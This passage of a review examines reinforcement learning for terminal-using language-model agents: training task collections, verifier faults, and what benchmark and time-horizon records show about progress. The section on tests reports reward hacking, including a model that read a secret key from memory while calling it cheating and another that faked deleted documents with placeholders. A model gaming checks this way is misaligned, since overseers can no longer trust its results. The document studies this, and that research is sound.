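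Some of the gain may also depend on the harness. On Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark of the same type, Ivison and colleagues' trained model gained 16.2 points in the harness used for training, 13.7 in OpenHands, 12.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 8.2 in Terminus-2. At least half of the improvement carried over to each unfamiliar harness.

### Difficulty and diversity

Ivison and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 13 task collections with the same recipe, which makes the results much easier to compare than those from separate papers. For six of the collections, they measured how often Gemini 3 Flash solved the tasks and how evenly the tasks covered nine domains. If pᵢ is the share of tasks in domain i and N is the number of domains, the balance score is

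exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / N

It equals 1 if every domain has the same share of the tasks and 1/9 (about 0.11) if one domain has all of them. Without this training, the model scored 20.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Training tasks | Solved by Gemini 3 Flash in one attempt (%) | Domain balance | Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-13K | 49 | 0.997 | 29.6 |
| Endless Terminals | 92 | 0.481 | 28.4 |
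| SWE-Smith | 54 | 0.146 | 27.3 |
| CLI-Gym | 41 | 0.283 | 24.6 |
| TermiGen | 57 | 0.646 | 21.2 |
| TerminalTraj | 54 | 0.363 | 15.9 |

Ivison and colleagues present difficulty and diversity as the strengths of their collection, TMAX-13K, but these results give little support to the idea that those qualities explain its gains. Training on Endless Terminals, by far the easiest collection, produced a score within 1.2 points of the score from TMAX-13K. Training on SWE-Smith, which has 95 per cent of its tasks in a single domain, produced a score within 2.3 points. The standard errors of these scores are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so chance could account for either difference. CLI-Gym was the hardest collection and produced a smaller gain than any of these three.

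Difficulty had a clearer effect on the number of attempts training required. By the end of training on Endless Terminals, every attempt succeeded in so many groups that the trainer needed seven times the minimum number of attempts to fill a batch.

Hard tasks may matter more for stronger models. Ivison and colleagues' recipe barely improved Qwen3.6-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 43.6 to 43.9 per cent. Fan and colleagues raised the same model's score on the same version of the benchmark by 14.4 points. They used seed tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved in at most four of eight attempts and that took it at least 30 turns on average. They also report better results than with methods that build new tasks around a model's current mistakes. But harder tasks may explain only part of their larger gain, because they also gave the agent a context about four times as long as Ivison and colleagues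 did, used the Claude Code harness and allowed four hours per test task.

Peng and colleagues tested diversity more directly by removing one of ten domains at a time from their demonstrations. The 4B model's average score over three benchmarks fell by 0.3 to 2.5 points each time, and fell most when they removed games. But the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone rose in six of the ten cases. All ten comparisons also use the same full-data run, so if that run scored high by chance, every removal would look harmful.

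### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Gandhi and colleagues got their best result from a model that had trained on demonstrations first, but Ivison and colleagues found that this step can make a newer model worse. Ivison's group fine-tuned two models on about 327,000 demonstrations, most of them from earlier projects. Qwen3-8B improved from 7.3 to 16.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench Lite and from 1.1 to 7.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 41.9 to 31.3 per cent on Lite and barely changed on 2.1.

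They think the score fell because Qwen3.5-9B was already strong and many of the demonstrations came from weaker teachers. A smaller set from a stronger teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, also lowered its score on Lite, to 35.5 per cent, though the uncertainty is large enough that this could be chance. They then used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5 without training it on demonstrations first, so they didn't find out whether reinforcement learning would have recovered the loss.

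Both steps helped the older Qwen3-8B. In the main experiment, demonstrations raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 1.1 to 5.3 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.4. On Lite, reinforcement learning contributed more, raising the score from 9.1 to 17.8 per cent. Demonstrations are therefore most useful when a model rarely succeeds by itself, as the theory of GRPO predicts. Even then, they aren't always necessary. Shen and colleagues improved Qwen3-8B without any by removing the tasks that were too hard for it and giving partial credit for each test passed, which raised the share of tasks with varied rewards from 49 to 86 per cent.

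### Transfer beyond terminal benchmarks

Terminal training also improves performance on some other tasks. Ivison and colleagues' 9B model rose from 46.2 to 55.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a flawed but widely used set of GitHub issues. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it rose from 72.2 to 93.3 per cent with access to a terminal. Part of the improvement came from using the terminal on geometry problems, which the model didn't do before training. The researchers didn't test the trained model without a terminal, so the result doesn't show that its mathematical reasoning improved.

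Shen and colleagues gave their models four attempts at each task in three programming benchmarks. With training, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 15 to 24 per cent for translating C into Rust, from 7.5 to 15 per cent for repairing short programs, and from 6.7 to 40 per cent for compiling real software. The last and largest gain was measured on only 15 tasks, of which the base model solved one and the trained model six.

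These tests all involve code or a tool that the model used in training, and they draw on the same habits, such as running a program and reading the error. Shen and colleagues describe a case in which three versions of Qwen3-8B had to set up a web server. The trained model passed all eight tests after adapting to a missing `sudo` command and an invalid configuration file. The base model passed only one, even with its reasoning mode turned on, when it wrote 11 times as much text. This is a single example, but it fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that multi-turn training mainly improves what an agent does after an error.

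### Tests that accept wrong work or reject right work

All of this training depends on the verifier, which can accept work that doesn't do the task or reject work that does. The printed tests for the Java task have the first fault, because none of them runs the program. An agent could count the ten events itself and type the five lines of the report, leaving both bugs in place. (The task's draft specification also calls for a check that the program runs, so the full set of tests may be stricter.)

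Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one repairs the program, three type the report by hand and four fail. With a test that runs the program on new data, GRPO gives the repair an advantage of +2.65 and every other attempt −0.38. With the weak test, the repair and the three typed reports all pass, and each gets +1. The repair's advantage is less than half what it was, and training makes typing the report more likely too. In total, the three typed reports get three times as much reinforcement as the one repair.

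Another of Shen and colleagues' tasks has the opposite fault. The agent must write a script that archives several projects and summarises the results in a JSON file. The instructions describe what the summary should contain but don't name its fields, and the tests require particular names, such as `archived_successfully`, and the status "ok". In all five attempts, GPT-5.4 chose other reasonable names and failed the same two tests. The reference solution passed because the agent that wrote it also wrote the tests.

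Ivison and colleagues give the most detailed measurement of how common such faults are. They had GPT-5.6 Sol assign one label to each of the 14,601 tasks in the first version of their collection.

| Label | Share of tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Tests too weak to enforce a correct solution | 76.4 |
| Answer or tests present in the starting files | 10.9 |
| No fault found | 7.7 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 3.0 |
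| Other faults | 2.0 |

A language model made these judgements, and the first label means that wrong work could pass, not that an agent had exploited the weakness. Shen and colleagues found a much lower rate, discarding 94 tasks, about 2 per cent, as badly designed. But they looked only at tasks on which every attempt had failed, where weak tests would rarely appear. Fan and colleagues kept 127 of 47,678 public terminal tasks. They report misaligned tests and broken containers among the rest, but their filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so the number rejected isn't an error rate. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a high rate of tests that reject correct work, though only among problems that models often failed.

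Weak tests can encourage reward hacking, in which a model tries to satisfy the verifier without doing the task. In a brief check of their 9B model's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases. In one, the model had to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher, but it read the key from the program's memory, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholders with the same names, and wrote the results by hand.

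Both attempts scored zero, so they didn't inflate the benchmark result. The check shows that a model can recognise a shortcut as illegitimate and still take it. But it doesn't measure how often this happens or compare the model with its version before training, so it can't show that training caused the behaviour.

### How much better tests help

Ivison and colleagues measured the benefit of reducing these faults. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote faulty tests and removed leaked answers in 12,440 tasks, and the team dropped another 1,036. The model trained on the repaired collection scored 65.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench Lite, compared with 59.8 per cent when trained on the original collection and 49.4 per cent before training. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 29.6 per cent with the repaired collection and 27.3 per cent with the original, a difference about as large as its standard error. The judge didn't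 label the repaired tasks again, so the number of remaining faults is unknown.

The original collection had already produced about two-thirds of the total gain on Lite, although the judge rated most of its tests as too weak. Weak tests do little harm if the model seldom finds the shortcuts they allow, because honest solutions also pass. The harm may grow as models get better at finding shortcuts, but these experiments used small models and can't measure that.

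Simple checks catch only some faults. Several of the pipelines confirm that an untouched container fails the tests, but a test that an agent can pass by typing out a report would also get through that check. Peng and colleagues have the model that writes each test imagine a lazy agent submitting dummy output, then an expert solving the task in an unusual way, and revise the test after each. Because these attempts are only imagined, the model can miss a shortcut that an agent would find in training. Shen and colleagues' judge works from records of real attempts, without the context in which the task was written, which is how it caught the hidden field names.

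Fan and colleagues also had people review accepted tasks during development. They turned each fault the automatic checks had missed into a new rule and continued until the reviewers found no more. Some tests also leave less room for shortcuts. For certain tasks, Ivison and colleagues run the agent's program on many random inputs and compare its output with that of a correct program. In the Java task, a test with a second file of events would reject the typed report and accept any working repair.

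## What the record of frontier models shows

Academic teams train fairly small models on a few thousand terminal tasks, while the companies that make the leading models train larger ones at a much greater scale. If this training produces new kinds of abilities, they should be visible across these companies' releases. But the companies publish few details and usually change several things between models.

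### What the laboratories have disclosed

DeepSeek has been unusually specific. Liu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, list the agent tasks used for the model's reinforcement learning.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Fixing issues in software repositories | 24,667 | Real repositories |
| Solving problems in a code notebook | 5,908 | Real notebook |
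| General tool use | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments |

An agent built the synthetic environments by filling a database, writing tools to query it, and proposing a task with a solution and a checking program. It then made the task harder in stages. One task is to plan a three-day trip under spending limits that depend on the hotel's price, so a valid plan is hard to find but easy to check. The team kept only tasks that the model had solved at least once in 100 attempts, so they were already within its capability boundary at that number of attempts.

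*DeepSeek-V3.2* also includes a kind of comparison that companies rarely publish. The team applied reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone to a version of the model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Its scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, although the training had not included their tools or environments. An experimental version of the model, which had reinforcement learning in only search and code environments, did not improve on the same benchmarks. The variety of environments therefore seems to matter for transfer. But both versions trained in reactive environments, so the comparison doesn't show what the same amount of single-turn training would have achieved.

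By September 2026 the operation was far larger. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a need for millions of sandboxes (isolated containers) running at once. Agents now build the coding environments from public GitHub repositories and the coding sessions of employees and partners. One agent chooses a starting point and decides what to check. Another sets up the container and removes traces of the answer. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector checks their attempts for faulty tests and possible shortcuts.

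Other companies' disclosures are hard to compare with DeepSeek's. Alibaba's Qwen team counts recorded interactions, Moonshot's Kimi-Dev paper counts agent trajectories, and Meta mentioned only a wider range of environments.

The available figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come mainly from third parties. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute. They cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By comparison, they put OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026 at about $19 billion.

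Interviewees also described how laboratories choose tasks. Several wanted tasks on which the model succeeds in at least 2 or 3 per cent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested also including some tasks with a success rate of zero, because they become learnable after the model trains on easier ones.

The number of environments may also be a poor measure of their value. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research report on agents that operate computer applications, argues that the bottleneck has moved from the number of environments to what each one contains. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many people quickly generate buggy website copies that are useless for training.

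### Three forecasts from 2025

In June 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, compared reinforcement learning with language modelling before GPT-3, when researchers fine-tuned a model separately for each task (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*). GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could do new tasks from a few examples. The founders expected training across thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect, producing agents that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

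They estimated how much training this would take from DeepSeek-R1, which had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of continuous work. Using as much computing for reinforcement learning as for a leading model's pretraining would require about a thousand times as much work, or roughly 6,000 years, which they rounded to 10,000 because of the uncertainties. To obtain so many tasks, they proposed having models reproduce existing software from a specification and testing the results against the original program.

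Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in this prediction, but they acknowledged that good tests take substantial engineering effort and doubted that the method would teach high-level management or planning outside software.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to arguments of this kind in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). He agreed that better environments would drive progress but expected progress to stay on trend. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which seems like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Companies were already improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend included those gains. If they now put more effort into environments, they would take it from other work that was nearly as productive.

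Greenblatt also said he would be wrong if companies had so far got little value from good environments and these turned out to be a much better use of resources than the alternatives, because progress would then rise above the trend. He thought reinforcement learning and reasoning models had probably already caused somewhat above-trend progress in 2025, but he did not count this as a massive break. He saw perhaps two such breaks in about 20 years: deep learning at scale and possibly generative pretraining.

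The philosopher Toby Ord took a more pessimistic view in October 2025, arguing that reinforcement learning had helped models mostly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. He used OpenAI's published charts of how its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored on a mathematics competition as the amount of computing increased. Letting a model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent. By his reading, the same gain from reinforcement learning alone needed about 10,000 times as much training.

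Ord argued that reinforcement learning had seemed cheap only because it began at such a small scale. Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs 0.1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.1 to 2, a factor of 1.8. The next tenfold increase raises it from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a reinforcement learning budget of more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining, so by the end of 2025 DeepSeek had at most about one cheap tenfold increase left.

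Ord's estimate depends on reading slopes from charts, some of which had no numbers on the compute axis. It also concerns mathematics problems, whereas an agent in a terminal can obtain information that its weights don't contain, so its training might scale differently.

### Time horizons and the Capabilities Index

Ability can jump, rising quickly at one point and then improving at its old rate, or its slope can change, so that it keeps improving faster than before even if no single release stands out. Barnett and colleagues predicted something closer to a jump, since GPT-3 was a single model with a visibly different way of being used.

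METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The next table gives this time horizon for six models.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
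| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A March correction by METR lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last value comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

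In the January table, the time horizon doubled every 89 days after the start of 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. At the faster rate, it grows about 17-fold in a year, and at the slower rate less than fourfold. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months. These recent estimates all imply faster growth than before 2024.

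The series can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to measure them. The estimates also depend on how evaluators count attempts that cheat the verifier.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score and covers a longer period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, an increase of about 16 points a year.

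The timing doesn't fit the idea that training in environments caused this change of slope. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch AI's index, and companies extended the method to a wide range of environments even later. The date of the break is an estimate, and a laboratory may use a method long before it releases a model trained with it. But the index shows no second acceleration in 2025 and 2026, when spending on environments grew rapidly.

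### How the forecasts have fared

So far nothing in the Capabilities Index looks like the step that Barnett and colleagues expected. They could reply that no one has shown training at the scale they described. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 85,267 tasks of four kinds. If each took a person an hour, they would represent about ten years of continuous work, a thousandth of the 10,000 years in the forecast. Spending more would not easily close the gap. At the $200 to $2,000 per task quoted to Barber and Denain, $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Even 5 million would have to average about 18 hours of human work each to reach 10,000 years. Generating tasks automatically costs less, which may be why Mechanize later described laboratories as buying very large numbers of cheaper environments.

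Greenblatt's view fits the Capabilities Index well, but its fit with METR's series depends on which trend he meant. He wrote that, by simple extrapolation, in three years AI systems would complete half of all month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. Going from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes to a working month of 167 hours in that time requires a doubling about every six and a half months, which is almost exactly the rate of the full series. At this rate, the best model of February 2026 would have had a time horizon of about 7 hours. At the faster rate since 2024, it would have been about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, above the first trend and slightly below the second.

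Greenblatt seems to have been too cautious when he guessed that building good environments mostly without human help might require models about three years away. A year later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* described agents that build, test and repair environments in bulk, although it also called its model's ability to construct tasks "far from perfect", and people still supply much of the source material. But the index is consistent with Greenblatt's broader expectation that such automation would speed up progress gradually, if at all.

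The slowdown that Ord's argument implies had not appeared in the index by September 2026. His argument could still be right, because he expected longer reasoning to keep raising scores, and the index doesn't hold reasoning length fixed. Better pretraining may also have raised scores. In a 2026 discussion of his work, Ord said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

### Terminal-Bench and its changing versions

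Terminal-Bench should be the most relevant public record, since its tasks closely resemble those in terminal training. But its team has changed it four times since May 2025.

| Version | Released | Tasks | An early leading score (%) | A later leading score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 52 (Warp, June 2025) | – |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 64.9 (first record in one tracker) | 82.0 (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
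| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83.4 (GPT-5.5) | 87.4 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34.4 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42.7 (Claude Opus 5) |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | – | 64.8 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* is the source for the dates, the task counts, and the later scores for versions 3.0 and 4.0. The version 1.0 score comes from Terminal-Bench's *News*, both version 2.0 scores from Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra score from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

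Changes to the benchmark largely account for the apparent collapse and recovery of scores in the table's last column. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8 per cent on version 2.1 and 33.8 per cent on version 3.0, whose tasks are harder and more varied. Version 4.0 then gave agents eight hours for every task, fixed faulty tasks and removed eight others. With no new training, Opus 5 rose from 42.7 per cent on version 3.0 to 53.9 per cent on version 4.0, and Opus 4.8 rose from 21.1 to 23.6 per cent. According to Terminal-Bench, such changes require every model to be run again.

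Codesota lists five successive records on Terminal-Bench 2.0: 64.9, 69.4, 77.3, 81.8 and 82.0 per cent. The largest gain between consecutive records is 7.9 points. Each record belongs to a combination of a model and a harness. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in a different harness, Terminus 2, where the model scored 73.2 per cent instead of 82.0.

The scores on version 4.0 are closer to a jump. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, solves 23.6 per cent of the tasks. Opus 5, released eight weeks later, solves 53.9 per cent, and Opus 5.5, released in September, solves 64.8 per cent. All three used the same harness, Claude Code. But on version 2.1, the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 brought only about ten points, from 78.9 per cent on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard to 89.1 per cent in DeepSeek's comparison. A benchmark is most sensitive to improvement when models solve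 about half of its tasks, so some of the difference between 30 points and 10 comes from the choice of tasks. The scores also can't show whether Opus 5 improved because of new environments, a different base model or something else.

### Reports of a change in late 2025

Many programmers felt that coding agents changed abruptly at the end of 2025. Karpathy wrote in early 2026 that they basically didn't work before December and basically worked afterwards. Willison also described an inflection point, which he linked to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He said the models had improved by an ordinary amount but had crossed a line that made much harder coding problems practical. Goedecke had dated the arrival of useful agents to mid-2025, so experienced users disagree about when the change happened.

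METR's figures show no jump at that point. Between GPT-5 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, the time horizon grew by about half. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would have more than doubled. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the reported change came from a fairly ordinary improvement.

For example, suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes, and checking an agent's attempt takes 15. If the attempt fails, the programmer still has to do the task by hand. If the agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time, using it takes 15 + 0.8 × 60 = 63 minutes on average, so it isn't worthwhile. At 30 per cent it takes 57 minutes, so the programmer has a reason to switch to the agent for every such task, although the average time has fallen by only six minutes. The reports are therefore good evidence that agents became useful, but weak evidence of how quickly their underlying ability grew.

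### Why the record can't isolate environments

Pretraining, model size, reasoning length and harnesses all changed over the same period. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows how much reasoning length and the harness can affect scores when the weights stay the same. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model scored between 84.1 and 90.6 per cent across eight harness configurations. Raising its reasoning effort from 25 to the maximum of 100 increased its score from 82.4 to 90.6 per cent. That 8.2-point gain is slightly larger than the 7.9-point gap between this model and its predecessor, V4-Flash, when both used maximum effort.

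Comparing different kinds of benchmark gives a better clue. The next table shows how the two DeepSeek models scored, in per cent.

| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions, no tools | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.5 | 63.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 54.4 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 7.6 | 30.0 |

On a set of very hard academic questions, the newer model gained 1.3 points without tools and 12.4 with them. A general improvement in knowledge or reasoning should have raised both scores. This suggests that much of the gain with tools came from training the model as an agent, and it is some of the best public evidence for this. But DeepSeek also changed the model's architecture, added a large memory component and, in the last stage of training, had the model learn from more than 40 teachers. Some of these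 changes could also help with long attempts that use tools.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, write that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o, and they credit major gains to more reinforcement learning. The claim does not come from OpenAI. If confirmed, it would rule out a change of base model as an explanation for the gains. But the gains could still come from training on single-turn problems, which is how the series began, rather than from training in reactive environments. They could also come from the later models reasoning for longer.

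People who think environments matter greatly can point to faster progress since 2024, DeepSeek's larger gains on tasks that use tools, and transfer from synthetic environments to unfamiliar benchmarks, though not to a jump in the Capabilities Index. Sceptics can reply that the index kept a nearly constant slope while laboratories expanded training in environments. That doesn't show the training contributed little, because the slope might have fallen without it. Only a matched comparison of training with and without feedback, run at a laboratory's scale, could show which side is right.
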